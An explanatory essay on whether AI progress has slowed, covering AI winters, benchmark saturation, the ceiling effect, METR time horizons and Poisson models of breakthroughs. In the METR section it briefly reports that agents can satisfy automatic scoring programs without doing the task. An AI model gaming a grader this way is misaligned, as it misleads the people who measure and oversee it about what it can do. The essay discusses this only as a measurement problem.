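# Has AI progress slowed, and if so, for want of breakthroughs or through a change of research direction?

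## The question and the episodes that raised it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or driving a car. Researchers have worked on it under that name since the mid-1950s, and several times since then observers have concluded that progress had stalled. They disagreed about whether it had really stopped, and just as much about the cause. The field may have used up its old ideas and found no new ones, or researchers may have turned to other methods and goals and made progress on those instead.

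Machine translation shows why the cause of a slowdown matters to forecasters and research funders. For about a decade the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA supported work on translating Russian by computer. In 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge the results. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, recounts that the committee found in November 1966 that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended spending on aids for human translators instead, while its chairman, John Pierce, separately urged support for computational linguistics, the study of language by computer. Hutchins grants that the translations of the time were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical, but its verdict on the technology did not last. Work revived in the 1980s with new approaches,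 as Hutchins describes in *Machine Translation*, and in January 2020 the BBC's *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an ‘AI winter’?* listed translation into practically every language among the tasks that machines had mastered. A sponsor looking at the bad translations of 1966 had good reason to stop paying if the problem seemed beyond computers, but good reason to pay for different methods if only the current ones seemed to have failed.

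### Some terms

For its first decades, AI mostly meant symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules and the computer applies logic to them. Expert systems, the commercial form of symbolic AI in the 1980s, stored human specialists' rules of thumb. The historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes one of them, XCON, which began with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for DEC's VAX computers into manufacturing configurations.

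A neural network consists of many simple numerical units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. It contains no hand-written rules; a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, example by example, until the outputs are close to the right ones. These strengths make up most of the network's parameters. Machine learning is the wider family of methods in which a program improves from examples, and it includes neural networks and many statistical techniques. Deep learning, the approach behind most of the AI of the past decade and more, is machine learning with neural networks of many layers.

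A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare one system with another, or this year's systems with last year's. For image recognition, researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Once the best systems score close to the maximum on a benchmark, researchers can no longer use it to tell which of them is better.

Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks for text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text from what came before it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (OpenAI, 2020) describes eight models, each pretrained on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The smallest had 125 million parameters and the largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion.

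Scaling means improving models by using more computation, data and parameters while keeping the method largely the same. GPT-3 was over a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-3 could carry out tasks after seeing a few examples or none, which GPT-2 mostly could not.

Reasoning training comes after pretraining and teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. It relies mostly on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvements to techniques that developers apply after pretraining, of which reasoning training is one.

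### When observers said that AI had stalled

After the ALPAC report of 1966, American funding for machine translation largely ended, and the belief spread that the field had failed. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill surveyed AI research for the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science. His report, *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the council in 1973, found that no part of the field had yet had the impact its researchers once promised. Many accounts date a first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, to the years that followed. Haigh disputes this in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, and reserves the term for the slump that began when the expert systems boom collapsed in the late 1980s and lasted through the 1990s and beyond. Between about 2018 and 2020, doubts arose about deep learning. Piekniewski (2018)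 argued in *AI winter is well on its way* that a decline was already visible, and Verena Rieser, a professor of conversational AI, told the BBC of "a general feeling of plateau". The latest debate began in late 2024, when Time and other outlets reported diminishing returns from ever larger language models, and it has continued into 2026.

The people who made these claims measured different things. Lighthill compared AI's achievements with the hopes of those who had entered the field around 1950 and 1960, and with what ordinary engineering had achieved in the meantime. One of his engineering examples was an automatic landing system for aircraft, built with classical control technology, for which the certifying authority had required a failure rate below one in ten million. Piekniewski looked at image-recognition accuracy relative to the computation used, how far self-driving cars went before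 a human had to take over, and how often the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng posted on Twitter. Tim Cross's *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, published in The Economist in June 2020, focused on unfulfilled promises, including robotaxis and the replacement of radiologists. A field can break such promises without slowing down if they were too large to begin with. Strictly speaking, a slowdown is a lasting fall in the underlying rate of progress, and claiming one means little until someone states how progress is measured.

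The purpose of a survey can also affect its findings. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* says Lighthill was asked for an unbiased view, while the AI pioneer John McCarthy, in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”*, thought the aim was to help decide on grant applications. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was worried that British research was not delivering the promised results. Haigh goes further, writing in Communications of the ACM that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. If he is right, the report's existence is poor evidence of a general stall, although Lighthill's technical complaints still have to be judged on their merits.

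The doubts of 2018 to 2020 were soon tested, at least for language. Piekniewski argued in 2018 that a network a thousand times the size of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network with some 60 million parameters, would apparently not be qualitatively better. More computation helped little without far more data, he argued, and in practice only simulated games could supply that much. Two years later OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had nearly three thousand times AlexNet's parameters, on ordinary text. In an article published within weeks of the GPT-3 paper, Cross still held that language systems would stay limited "without another breakthrough". Piekniewski may well have been right about the image networks and cars of 2018, but he had not shown that the same limit applied to language, where data turned out to be plentiful.

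### What could explain a stall

An apparent stall has at least six possible explanations, and they can all be true at once. For example, researchers can run out of known methods for a hard problem, which disappoints sponsors, and that disappointment can push researchers into other work. It therefore helps to consider what one would expect to see if each explanation were true.

The stall may be an artefact of measurement. The most common form is the ceiling effect, in which gains on a test shrink because scores are nearing the maximum, even if the systems are still improving. A bad comparison can also make progress appear to stall. ALPAC printed recent samples from four translation systems beside twelve sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the older sentences read better. Hutchins calls this perhaps a major flaw, since the 1954 program had to handle only a restricted set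 of sentences, while the later systems translated scientific prose that nobody had prepared for them. If measurement is to blame, scores should flatten near the top of the scale on some tests while still rising on others of the same ability, and a harder test should again separate the strong systems from the weak ones. A stall that appears equally on new, difficult tests needs another explanation.

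An apparent slowdown may also be a lull, a stretch with little visible progress although the underlying rate has not changed. Lulls are expected when advances come in large, irregular steps. Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in the field, reminded Time that GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3 and took roughly a hundred times the computation. An ordinary lull should last no longer than earlier ones, and the inputs (computers, money, staff) should keep growing. The next advance should then bring systems back up to the level that the old trend would have given. If systems stay below that trend and keep falling further behind it, progress has slowed.

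People who say that the science has run dry usually mean that breakthroughs are scarce. A breakthrough is a new idea or result that makes possible a range of work that was not possible before. It differs from a jump in performance, which may come from a larger budget. Gary Marcus, a researcher at New York University, had this explanation in mind when he told the BBC that current techniques could carry the field only so far and that it needed real innovation. If he was right about a given period, researchers should stay on the same problems with steady or rising support and produce mostly refinements. Enlarging existing systems should improve results only slightly. Recovery should follow an identifiable new idea and reach several problems that had stalled at the same time. If progress picks up without such an idea, merely because someone spent more on the old method, then a lack of ideas did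 not cause the slowdown.

A change of direction is a shift in the methods, goals, name or people of a field, whether or not its rate of progress changes. Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, described one version in 1984, when he warned colleagues of a coming collapse in which, as Haigh quotes him in Communications of the ACM, "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." Something like that happened to neural networks, which researchers went on developing as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition" while "AI" meant symbolic programs. If a field has changed direction, people, papers and money should leave one line of work and turn up in another. Progress should slow in the first and hold steady or speed up in the second. Anyone who counts only work labeled "AI" will then see a decline that a wider count does not show. If researchers return to the abandoned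 line, progress there should resume even without a new idea.

The remaining problems may be harder. Lighthill thought so, and gave a general reason, the combinatorial explosion: the number of ways to combine the items in a body of knowledge grows explosively as items are added. A program that must choose among ten options at every step faces a hundred sequences after two steps and a million after six, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill observed that in theorem-proving the explosion rapidly cancelled out the gains from faster machines. If growing difficulty is the cause, effort should rise while research productivity, the progress per unit of effort, falls. Rival teams with different methods should also slow down at about the same point. A shortage of breakthroughs also makes rising effort yield little progress, so the two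 causes are easy to confuse. After a good idea arrives, the old pace should return and last for some time if only the idea was lacking, but if the problems are getting harder, the gain should be brief and the next idea should yield less.

Finally, a field can slow because less goes into it. If cuts to money or computing time caused the slowdown, they should come before the drop in results, output per unit of effort should hold roughly steady, and work should recover once support returns. The order matters because sponsors also cut funds in response to a stall. Deliberate restraint is a special case. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training larger systems, according to Time. Had developers complied, outside observers would have seen progress stop while money, machines and ideas remained plentiful. The evidence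 for restraint is therefore a dated decision to hold back, along with usable capacity that its owners leave unused.

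## Apparent and real slowdown: what the measures show

The level of AI progress is how well systems perform at a given moment, the rate is how much that level rises in a year, and acceleration is the change in the rate. In a slowdown the level usually keeps rising, but by less each year, so a run of new records does not refute a claim of slowdown. A lack of acceleration does not support the claim either, because the rate may be steady. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model, the best score has risen at a steady rate since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that the rate had jumped by 90% in April 2024, so progress on the index has accelerated over a longer period.

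Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the unit. METR, a research group in Berkeley, rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In hours, each gain is much larger than the last. METR plots the same figures on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, and most of the points lie near a straight line. The data therefore support a report of acceleration if one counts hours gained, or of a steady rate if one counts doublings.

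### Four kinds of progress

"Progress" can also mean different things. Test performance is the score on a benchmark. Usefulness in real work is how much of a person's job a system can take over or improve. Scientific understanding is knowing why a method works and where it will fail. Output per researcher is the amount of code, experiments or papers each scientist produces, regardless of their value.

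Research activity and overall progress can move at different speeds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running programs and reading the results.) OpenAI nonetheless expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind these figures, because the work that agents cannot do becomes the bottleneck. It also noted that its computing power had grown over the same period, which by itself allows more experiments.

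The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sees a precedent in software engineering. He says many teams now have AI write nearly all their code and ship somewhat faster, but it remains unclear whether their users are better off. He describes a similar gap in science, where individual researchers produce more while collective progress has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI could widen this gap because researchers who consult the same few models end up with similar ideas. Institutions miss the gap, he says, because they can count output immediately but can judge progress only in retrospect.

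Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), suspects that many recent gains in programming came more from tools wrapped around the models, such as code interpreters and automatic checks, than from enlarging the models. METR's chart would look the same in either case, so it cannot show which line of research produced the gains.

### The ceiling effect

A test score cannot exceed 100%, and this alone can make steady improvement look like a slowdown. Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly triple every year. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so even odds mean a score of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 mean 75%. The table shows this model's progress over four years on an easy test and on a hard one where it starts with odds of 1 to 81.

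| Year | Odds, easy test | Score | Gain in points | Odds, hard test | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | – | 1 to 81 | 1.2% | – |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 | 1 to 27 | 3.6% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 15 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25 |

The model's odds of a correct answer improve by the same factor every year on both tests, but its yearly gain in score shrinks to a tenth of its original size on the easy test and grows tenfold on the hard one. This happens because a small percentage rise in the odds adds to the score in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current score written as a fraction. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.012 at 98.8%, the same improvement in the odds raises the higher score by only about a twentieth as much.

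The example shows that falling gains are compatible with steady improvement, but a real slowdown would also produce falling gains on the easy test. Gains may also fall because the last unsolved questions are harder than the rest, or because the answer key contains errors that put the real maximum below 100%. Deciding between these explanations requires a second test on which scores still have room to rise.

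El Louadi (2025) draws the stronger conclusion, though his evidence is weaker. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, he argues against forecasts that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. One of his charts shows annual research and development spending growing from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He reads this as diminishing returns on research effort.

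The inference leaves out the starting scores. From a score of 50%, a gain of 16.1 points nearly doubles the odds of a correct answer. A gain of 3.6 points raises the odds by about a sixth from 50%, by some 60% from 90%, and nearly fourfold from 95%. The year with the smaller gain in points may therefore have brought the larger improvement, depending on the starting scores. El Louadi also cites sources for the spending but none for the MMLU gains, and he compares the investment of an entire industry with results on a single exam that few developers were still trying to beat by 2025. The line of "observed" progress in his other main chart combines the growth of computation with a published scaling law, so it shows what the law predicts for that much computation, not what the models achieved. He may be right that returns are falling, but he would need a measure on which scores were not nearing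 the maximum, and on the Epoch index growth sped up during the years in question.

### How many tests have stopped working

MMLU is one of many benchmarks that no longer tell the best models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks to find out how many still do. The paper calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level the test seems to allow. If the scores bunch together below that level, it calls this stagnation. Stagnation can come from a faulty or noisy test, but also from a weakness that all current models share, which is what a real stall would look like.

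To build their sample, the researchers collected 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports from major developers and added others from widely cited papers. They kept those with clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards, then filled gaps, for instance in languages other than English. For each benchmark, they took the five best scores and divided the difference between first and fifth place by its standard error, roughly the difference that chance would produce. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the result. The index is close to 1 when the five scores are too close to distinguish from noise and close to 0 when they are clearly spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

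The number of tests that pass that mark depends heavily on how noise is estimated. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions in each test with its square root. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test of 10,000 questions. If the test is treated as having 100 questions, the gap is well within the noise and the index is about 0.8, so the test counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the same gap is four and a half standard errors and the index is practically zero. When the researchers used the full sizes, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking tests by saturation than for establishing whether "nearly half" have failed.

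The index is also limited as evidence of a slowdown because its formula measures how closely scores bunch together, with no separate term for how high they are. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. They acknowledge that a test can have a high index value even when performance is low. The 29 tests may therefore include some that models have mastered and others on which every model is stuck at a low score, and the count doesn't show how many there are of each.

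In the study's joint statistical model, older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Age alone had a weak effect that was not statistically significant, with 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but with only four private benchmarks, the study could hardly have detected one. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to be less saturated than others of the same age.

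Errors in a benchmark can also make scores plateau. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. Many of the tasks that models kept failing had checks that rejected correct solutions, which hid progress. Scores also depended increasingly on whether a model had seen the relevant code in training, which exaggerated progress. Both errors could affect the same model's score.

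### Measures without a maximum

The Epoch Capabilities Index is one attempt to get around benchmark ceilings. Epoch AI uses the scores of many models on many benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model's expected score rises with its capability relative to the benchmark's difficulty, along an S-shaped curve like the one behind the table above. Equal steps in capability multiply the odds of a correct answer by equal factors. Old and new models can be compared without being tested on the same benchmarks, as long as enough models in between have been tested on both the easy benchmarks and the hard ones. When the leading models approach the maximum score on one benchmark, harder benchmarks can still separate them, and the scale continues upwards.

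This works only while hard tests are available. If a model answers almost every question correctly, its ability could exceed what the tests require by a little or a lot, and its score can't show which. For Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI gives a score of 154 with a 90% confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to about half a year of progress at the current rate. The index also depends on the kinds of problems in the chosen benchmarks. If they are mostly short, self-contained problems with checkable answers, a rise of 14 points shows improvement on such problems but doesn't measure how much more of a job the model can do. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures and found strong evidence of it on three, so whether progress appears to have accelerated can depend on the measure.

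METR avoids the ceiling by rating models on the length of tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. This scale has no maximum, since someone can always devise a longer task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) timed skilled people on two existing collections of software and research tasks and on 66 new, shorter ones. METR then had models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success, about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

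Somebody has to devise each test task and then pay experts to complete it. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its abilities, and by early 2026 it had few left. Lee reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". The estimate was twice that of the leading model two months earlier. Lee concludes that nobody can say whether this acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, and the interval supports his conclusion because its lower end is below the previous record.

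The measured time horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On these figures, halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. If the curve keeps that shape, the model reaches 95% only on tasks of around two minutes. A later model, Claude Mythos, solved so many of METR's tasks that some commentators thought the chart was broken. Marcus argues that there was still plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%, and that a graph of 50% success cannot show whether a system is reliable. He is right about the room for improvement, but a higher required success rate makes the estimate depend more on short tasks, where a few odd failures can shift it considerably.

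METR scores its tasks automatically, so an agent may satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. METR must then decide whether to count such a run as a success, count it as a failure or discard it. If a model cheats often, this decision can change its measured time horizon considerably, and a change in how often models cheat from one generation to the next can be mistaken for a change in ability.

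In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to the tasks themselves. He quotes METR's own list of how they differ from ordinary work: solutions must be suitable for automatic scoring, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have consequences. He also considers the sample of human testers too small and too closely connected to METR, and concludes that the chart shows almost nothing of substance. That conclusion is too strong if the question is how fast the time horizons are growing. If the tasks are too easy by a constant factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the growth rate is unaffected. The factor may not be constant, however, because developers train models by reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check. Models may well be improving faster on METR's kind of task than on the messier work Witkin has in mind, in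 which case the measured growth rate would also be too high.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes a graded measure that METR has since tried, the "expenditure horizon". This is the amount of money that would produce the same improvement whether spent on an AI agent or on human work. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took very roughly $2,500 of human work. Six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000 per run, had horizons between zero and $3,300. GPT-5 produced no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 managed about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The measure has no pass mark at which models' scores could bunch together, but it covers only one contest and relies on a shaky estimate of human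 effort.

### When tests run ahead of work

All these ceilings make progress look slower than it is. The opposite mistake is to assume that gains on tests carry over to work, and Ramez Naam (2026) accuses forecasters of making it in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In November 2026 he compared the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with 80% success, as implied by benchmark trends, with the lengths OpenAI and Google report from internal use. For matching models, the benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the best system as of 1 September, the benchmark trend gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam adds that the gap widened between June and October.

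Google's figure, which Naam reports, comes from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the follow-up to its September report, estimates that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These numbers allow a rough check of Naam's estimate. If each group of tasks is placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, METR's kind of curve through the two October rates crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, so Naam's 12 minutes is plausible. The same method applied to the March rates gives about 50 minutes at 50% success and 13 minutes at 80%. Two points are little data for a curve, but these estimates suggest that between March and October the horizon grew to more than two and a half times its length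 at 50% success and by only about a quarter at 80%. Naam's finding of slow growth may therefore hold for reliable work and still be wrong for work where somebody checks the result and tries again.

His benchmark figures are less secure. The 26.7 hours is converted from scores on the Epoch index, not measured by METR. For Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, METR measured 27 minutes at 80% success, only a little over twice OpenAI's implied 12 minutes. The agents at OpenAI were almost a year newer, so the true gap for equal models is probably a good deal larger than twofold. But much of the factor of 133 must come from the conversion, which extrapolates a relationship observed in weaker models to a range where METR had hardly any tasks.

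The two sides also measure different things under the same name:

- METR timed people doing its tasks, while OpenAI estimates how long a person would have needed.
- METR's tasks stay largely the same from one model to the next. OpenAI's are whatever its researchers choose to hand over, and the company warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in that choice, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). Researchers who learn what agents are good at will push the success rate up, and researchers who grow bolder will push it down.
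- METR's scoring programs check a result against fixed criteria. In the September report, OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether a task had succeeded and left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain.
- METR's models work alone. At OpenAI a person can step in, and in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the September data, somebody had done so at least once. The November rates, which count unaided work, are the better match.

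Real work also includes tasks that nobody could finish, such as getting a bad idea to work. Naam lists this among the objections he replies to. It matters most when the required success rate is high, because impossible tasks limit the rate any agent can reach. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Allowing for this in the rough calculation above raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to a little over half an hour, which is far too little to close a gap of thirtyfold or more.

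The remaining claim is that agents can do much less of the work in these companies, reliably and alone, than a reader of the benchmark charts would expect. That describes their current ability and tells us little about how fast they are improving. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's study of Anthropic, also from November 2026, found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate rests on the Epoch index and includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz and Naam both complain that some of the key evidence is missing from the study's public version. Agents could be improving twice as fast as before on tests and still be able to finish only short jobs unaided.

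### Why users may not notice

Most people outside AI companies judge AI by the chatbot they use. In *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), Garrison Lovely argues that this has become a poor guide because progress has moved to areas ordinary users do not see. Lovely, a journalist, had predicted that the next generation of models would disappoint, but he changed his mind after the first reasoning models appeared. According to OpenAI, o3 beat human experts by nearly 20% on doctoral-level science questions in their own fields, and within a year the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% to about 72%. Meanwhile, people were still using chatbots that could not count the letters in "strawberry". The day after OpenAI announced o3, Lovely found headlines in several major newspapers suggesting that AI was slowing down.

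Both impressions can be accurate because of the ceiling effect. The model already handled recipes and polite emails well in 2023, so someone who asks only for those will barely notice the next threefold improvement in its odds of success. A chemist whose problems the old model nearly always got wrong is on the right-hand side of the table, where the same improvement looks like a sudden leap.

Some of Lovely's evidence is now in doubt. He cited a study in which materials scientists with AI assistance discovered 44% more materials, but MIT later concluded that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. The rise in scores on SWE-bench Verified is also in question, because OpenAI itself has raised doubts about training exposure. If progress is invisible to most people, as Lovely argues, their experience cannot count against it, and one has to rely on specialists, many of whom work for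 the companies concerned. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are large sacrifices, but they are hypothetical, and the researchers' employer sells the product.

Even specialists at the same company have reason to disagree about AI progress. OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but in only 25% of attempts at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A researcher who monitors training runs can therefore leave most of that work to an agent, while a colleague who writes the code still has to do most of it by hand. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives the company's figures for broader categories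 from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

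## Telling a lull from a slowdown

Even a good measure records only the past, and a forecaster wants to know whether a flat stretch will last. That depends on whether the underlying rate of progress has held, as in a lull, or fallen, as in a slowdown. For breakthroughs, the underlying rate is the average number to expect per year, given the people, money, machines and open questions of the time. Nobody can observe this rate, only the dates of past breakthroughs, and for the first years after the latest one, a field in a lull and a field that has slowed both show no new breakthroughs.

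### Breakthroughs as random arrivals

If breakthroughs arrive at random and independently, at a constant average rate of λ per year, they form a Poisson process, and the probability that *t* years pass without one is e^(−λ*t*). In a field that averages one breakthrough every four years, λ is 1/4, so the probability that a gap lasts at least eight years is e^(−2), or about 13.5%.

Sixty years of such a field's history contain about 15 gaps. The chance that all 15 are shorter than eight years is 0.865^15, or about 11%, so there is about an 89% chance that at least one is that long. A gap of twice the average length is therefore close to normal, even in a healthy field. Among twenty such fields, we should expect two or three to be more than eight years past their last breakthrough at any given time.

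In this process, a long gap also makes the next breakthrough neither more nor less likely to come soon. After eight years without one, the expected wait is still four years.

A long gap since the last breakthrough is evidence of a slowdown if it is more probable under a slowdown than under an unchanged rate. If breakthroughs still arrive at random, once every four years on average, the probability of seeing none for *t* years is e^(−*t*/4). If they stopped right after the last one, the probability is 1, which is e^(*t*/4) times as high. This ratio reaches 20 after 4 × ln 20, or about 12 years. If the rate instead halved, to one breakthrough every eight years, the ratio is e^(*t*/8) and takes about 24 years to reach 20.

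| Years without a breakthrough | Probability if nothing has changed | Odds for "stopped" over "unchanged" | Odds for "halved" over "unchanged" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 2.7 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 8 | 13.5% | 7.4 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 12 | 5.0% | 20 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 16 | 1.8% | 55 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 24 | 0.25% | 400 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

These odds measure the weight of the evidence, but the conclusion also depends on what one believed beforehand. An observer who starts with a 10% probability of a complete stop and a 90% probability of no change should put the probability of a stop at about 45% after eight empty years and about 69% after twelve.

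A halved rate is even harder to detect than the table suggests, because the probability that it produces a 24-year drought is only e^(−3), about 5%. Usually another breakthrough comes first, and then one has to count breakthroughs over a long period. Each year without a breakthrough multiplies the odds that the rate has halved by about 1.13, and each breakthrough halves those odds. If the rate really has halved, counting breakthroughs alone takes close to eighty years, on average, to bring the odds to 20 to 1, which is longer than a research career.

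Counting smaller advances shortens the wait. If there are four a year instead of one every four years, the same calculation gives about five years. This is a good reason to watch continuous measures such as the Epoch index, but the shorter wait helps only if small advances and breakthroughs slow down together. They may not, because refinements can continue when a method is nearly exhausted, or stop while somebody is working on its replacement.

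### When the assumptions fail

Breakthroughs are probably not independent. A good idea makes related ideas easier to find and attracts people and money, so breakthroughs tend to cluster. Suppose they always come in pairs, with one pair every eight years on average. The average rate is still one breakthrough every four years, but the gap between pairs now has a 37% chance of lasting at least eight years. A drought must also last 24 years, rather than 12, to favour "stopped" by 20 to 1.

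Growing research effort has the opposite effect. If the arrival rate rises in proportion to effort, and effort doubles every eight years, the chance of an eight-year gap falls to under 6%, and a gap of about eight years is enough for odds of 20 to 1. But if the problems get harder as fast as effort grows, the rate stays constant and the original numbers apply. How strongly an eight-year gap suggests a slowdown therefore depends on how quickly the problems are getting harder.

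The rate itself is also uncertain. Five breakthroughs in twenty years would suggest one every four years, but that record is compatible with true rates from about one every two years to one every twelve. Averaging over the rates that fit the record, without assuming anything beforehand about their order of magnitude, raises the time without a breakthrough needed to favor "stopped" by 20 to 1 from 12 years to about 16.

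Observers must also agree on what counts as a breakthrough. If one observer counts a breakthrough every four years and a stricter one accepts only half of them, the stricter observer's rate is one every eight years, and at that rate an eight-year drought has a probability of 37%. People also often recognise a breakthrough only some years after it happens. In speech recognition, the drought was probably over before the best-known article declaring the field dead appeared. If recognition takes three years, the last three years of any drought carry no information, and a drought must last three years longer to meet any threshold for a slowdown.

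### Speech recognition in the 2000s

In *Rest in Peas* (May 2010), the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead. He wrote that its accuracy had stopped improving in 2001 at about 80%, while people reached up to 98%. More data and computing power had made no difference, he argued, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found the situation unchanged in 2006. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had moved its money elsewhere, and no project in Microsoft's speech group still aimed at human-level recognition.

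A speech recogniser of that time cut the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, called frames. A hidden Markov model represented each word as a chain of short states, each standing for part of a speech sound. A Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of bell-shaped curves, estimated how well a frame fitted each state. A separate language model estimated which words were likely to follow one another. In Fortner's example, "serve as the inspiration" is ten times more likely than the similar-sounding "serve as the installation", so the program would choose "inspiration" unless the sound matched "installation" much better.

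Researchers compared systems by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Their standard material for conversational speech was Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers on a set topic. The table combines results listed in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) with two Microsoft results, for 2011 and 2016.

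| Year | Laboratory | Method for matching sound | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | Gaussian mixtures | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge | Gaussian mixtures | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | Gaussian mixtures | 15.2% (in a different evaluation) |
| 2011 | Microsoft | deep network | 16.1% (without adapting to the speaker) |
| 2015 | IBM | deep networks | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | deep networks | 5.8% |

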